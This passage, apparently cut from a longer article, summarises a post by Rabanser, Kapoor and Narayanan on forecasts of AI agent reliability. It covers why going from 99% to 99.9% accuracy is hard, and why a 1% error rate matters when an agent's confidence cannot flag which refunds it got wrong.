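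The two readings also imply different forecasts. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton study, acknowledge that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the current trend stayed linear, but they do not expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. At 99%, an agent that processes 10,000 refunds would get about 100 wrong, and if its confidence did not help identify the errors, the company would not know which refunds to check.
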